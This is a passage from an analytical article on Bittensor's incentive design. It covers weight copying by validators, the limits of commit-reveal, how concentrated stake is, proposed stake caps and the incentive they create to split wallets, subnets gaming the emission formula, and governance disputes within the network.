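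If copiers hold most of the stake and all submit the last published consensus, the next consensus will be the same. Their old scores will therefore always match the current consensus, however long the delay. If X gets worse and one honest validator notices and lowers her score for it, she departs from the consensus and loses pay. Commit-reveal does not remove this uninformative equilibrium. Opentensor's tests could not detect the problem because they added one small copier and left everyone else's scores unchanged.

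Hiding scores also does not stop validators from sharing them privately before the deadline. A person who runs several validators can evaluate contributors once and submit the same scores from each. Inference Labs' *Proof of Weights* argues that submitted scores alone are not enough evidence that a validator did the work.

Opentensor recommends commit-reveal only where a contributor's real performance becomes known later, as with weather forecasts. For tasks without a known right answer, such as summarising text, it proposes peer prediction. One suggestion is to pay validators for agreeing more about the same contributor than about different ones. The scores would still have to stay hidden, because a validator who saw a peer's scores could copy them for each contributor. Opentensor also suggests occasional tests with known answers, but leaves them for future work. As of August 2026, Bittensor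 still described a system that rewards closeness to the stake-weighted median.

### Claims about copying since 2024

An improved version of commit-reveal came out in December 2024, according to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*. In February 2025 the feature was still off by default, so it protected only subnets whose owners had turned it on.

By August 2025, the staking firm TrustedStake was claiming that copiers' advantage in returns had become "negligible" because of the network's defences and the firm's own way of spreading customers' tokens. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* reports the claim and the firm's pledge to avoid copiers. TrustedStake sells access to validators, so it has an obvious interest in reassuring customers. Even if the claim is right, copiers earning equal returns would still be better off overall, because they do not pay for evaluation.

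Bittensor states in its August 2026 guide that commit-reveal makes copying "impossible", but also warns that nothing can prevent copying if contributors' rankings hardly change. The 2024 tests fit the warning better than the claim. There seem to be no independent measurements of how many validators still copy, so it is unclear how well the defence works in practice.

### Who holds the stake

A stake-weighted median protects against a dishonest minority of tokens, but that minority may belong to many owners or only a few. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed nearly 6.7 million daily records from 64 subnets, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. Both work at FLock.io, another decentralised-AI firm, so they may have an interest in finding faults in a larger rival, but their data come from public records that others can check.

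In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half the subnets, under 1 per cent of wallets held a majority of it. A briber or a colluding group could therefore control the scores by winning over very few token holders.

These figures partly reflect the large number of contributors, who need little stake to do their work. Among validators alone, the richest 1 per cent held a median of 66 per cent of the stake. Lui and Sun also seem to count every wallet that took part at any time in almost two years, since some of their subnets have more than 10,000 wallets, although a subnet now has room for only 256 participants at a time. The richest 1 per cent in those subnets is therefore at least 100 wallets.

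The snapshots of holdings at particular times are easier to interpret. In these, the median share of wallets needed for a majority is 1 to 2 per cent, or about three to five wallets in a full subnet of 256 participants. The number of people could be smaller, since one person can own several wallets, but a wallet that controls a lot of stake may represent thousands of small holders who have delegated their tokens.

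Lui and Sun also found that pay followed stake more closely than performance:

| Correlation of pay with | Validators | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| "Performance" | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

They conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality. The payout rule directly ties validators' pay to their stake, so doubling a validator's stake doubles its pay for the same scores. The link between stake and pay is more surprising for contributors, because the rule ignores their stake. But Bittensor's model adds earnings to stake, so well-paid contributors may have larger stakes because of their pay.

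The performance measures are also poor. A validator's performance is how close her scores are to the consensus, so a copier does very well. A contributor's performance is her "trust" score, which Bittensor defines as the proportion of the stake-weighted scores she receives that remains after clipping. If every validator gives a contributor the same low score, nothing gets clipped and her trust is perfect. A weak correlation between trust and pay is therefore little evidence about whether better work earns more.

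To discourage copying, Lui and Sun suggest basing more of validators' pay on closeness to the consensus. This would probably encourage copying instead, because copiers are especially good at matching the consensus.

### Caps, concave weights and split wallets

To make a takeover harder, Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile of wallet stakes, so that tokens above that level would carry no weight. On past data, the cap raised the median share of wallets needed for a majority from between 1 and 2 per cent to about 20 per cent. They also tried concave weights, such as the square root or logarithm of a wallet's stake, which reduce large holdings more gradually, but these made the required share only two to three times larger.

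The tests recalculated past holdings as if nobody would react to the new rules, but both rules give a large holder a reason to split her stake between wallets. Suppose the cap is 1,000 tokens per wallet and she owns 50,000. If she spreads them evenly across fifty wallets, all of them count, instead of the 1,000 that would count in a single wallet.

Making weight a concave function of stake encourages splitting, just as payout rules with c below 1 do. Under a square-root rule, dividing 10,000 tokens equally among ten wallets raises the total weight from 100 to 316.

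No formula based only on the stake in each wallet can reduce the influence of large holdings without rewarding owners who split them across wallets. Let f(s) be the weight of a wallet with stake s. To ensure that splitting never increases an owner's total weight, f(a + b) must be at least f(a) + f(b) for all stakes a and b. But to reduce the influence of large holdings, f(a + b) must be smaller than f(a) + f(b) for some a and b.

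Bittensor limits how far a holder can split stake across wallets. Validators need a permit and a minimum stake, typically 1,000, and each subnet has a limited number of places. Under the square-root rule, a minimum of 1,000 tokens would limit someone with 10,000 tokens to ten wallets. The cap could still slow a takeover if places were scarce or expensive. But the largest holders, whom the cap is meant to restrain, can meet a minimum stake most easily. Applying the cap to people instead of wallets would avoid this problem, but the network would then need to check who its participants are.

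### Power outside the scores

Lui and Sun's data end the day before a major change to the rules. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new tokens among subnets. In February 2025 the network gave each subnet its own token and began dividing new tokens according to the market prices of the subnet tokens. In November 2025 it switched to a formula based on how much stake flowed into and out of each subnet. The measurements therefore describe the network under its earlier rules, though within subnets, validators' scores of contributors are still weighted by stake.

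The later formula has created a new way to game the division of tokens. Gaspar explains in *State of Bittensor* that when contributors sell their earnings, the outflows reduce the subnet's future share. A subnet can avoid this by destroying the tokens meant for its contributors. In April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99 per cent of them. Validators' scores, however accurate, could make almost no difference to contributors' pay in those subnets. Gaspar also reports that the top 20 to 50 holders own most of the tokens in circulation in many subnets, so ownership has probably remained concentrated. He declares a financial interest in the network's success, which makes his criticisms somewhat more credible than his praise.

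Some control over Bittensor does not depend on stake. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, only a group of entities called the Triumvirate can upgrade the blockchain, and a single foundation runs the computers that maintain it. Co-founder Jacob Steeves has a roadmap for full decentralisation by about December 2027.

Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left the network in April 2026 in a dispute over Steeves's influence. Its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor "decentralization theatre" in a statement on X, quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare accused Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant's subnets and selling tokens to pressure the company. Steeves replied on X that he has no power to suspend such payments, as reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.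 BTC-ECHO found no independent confirmation of Covenant's allegations at the time.
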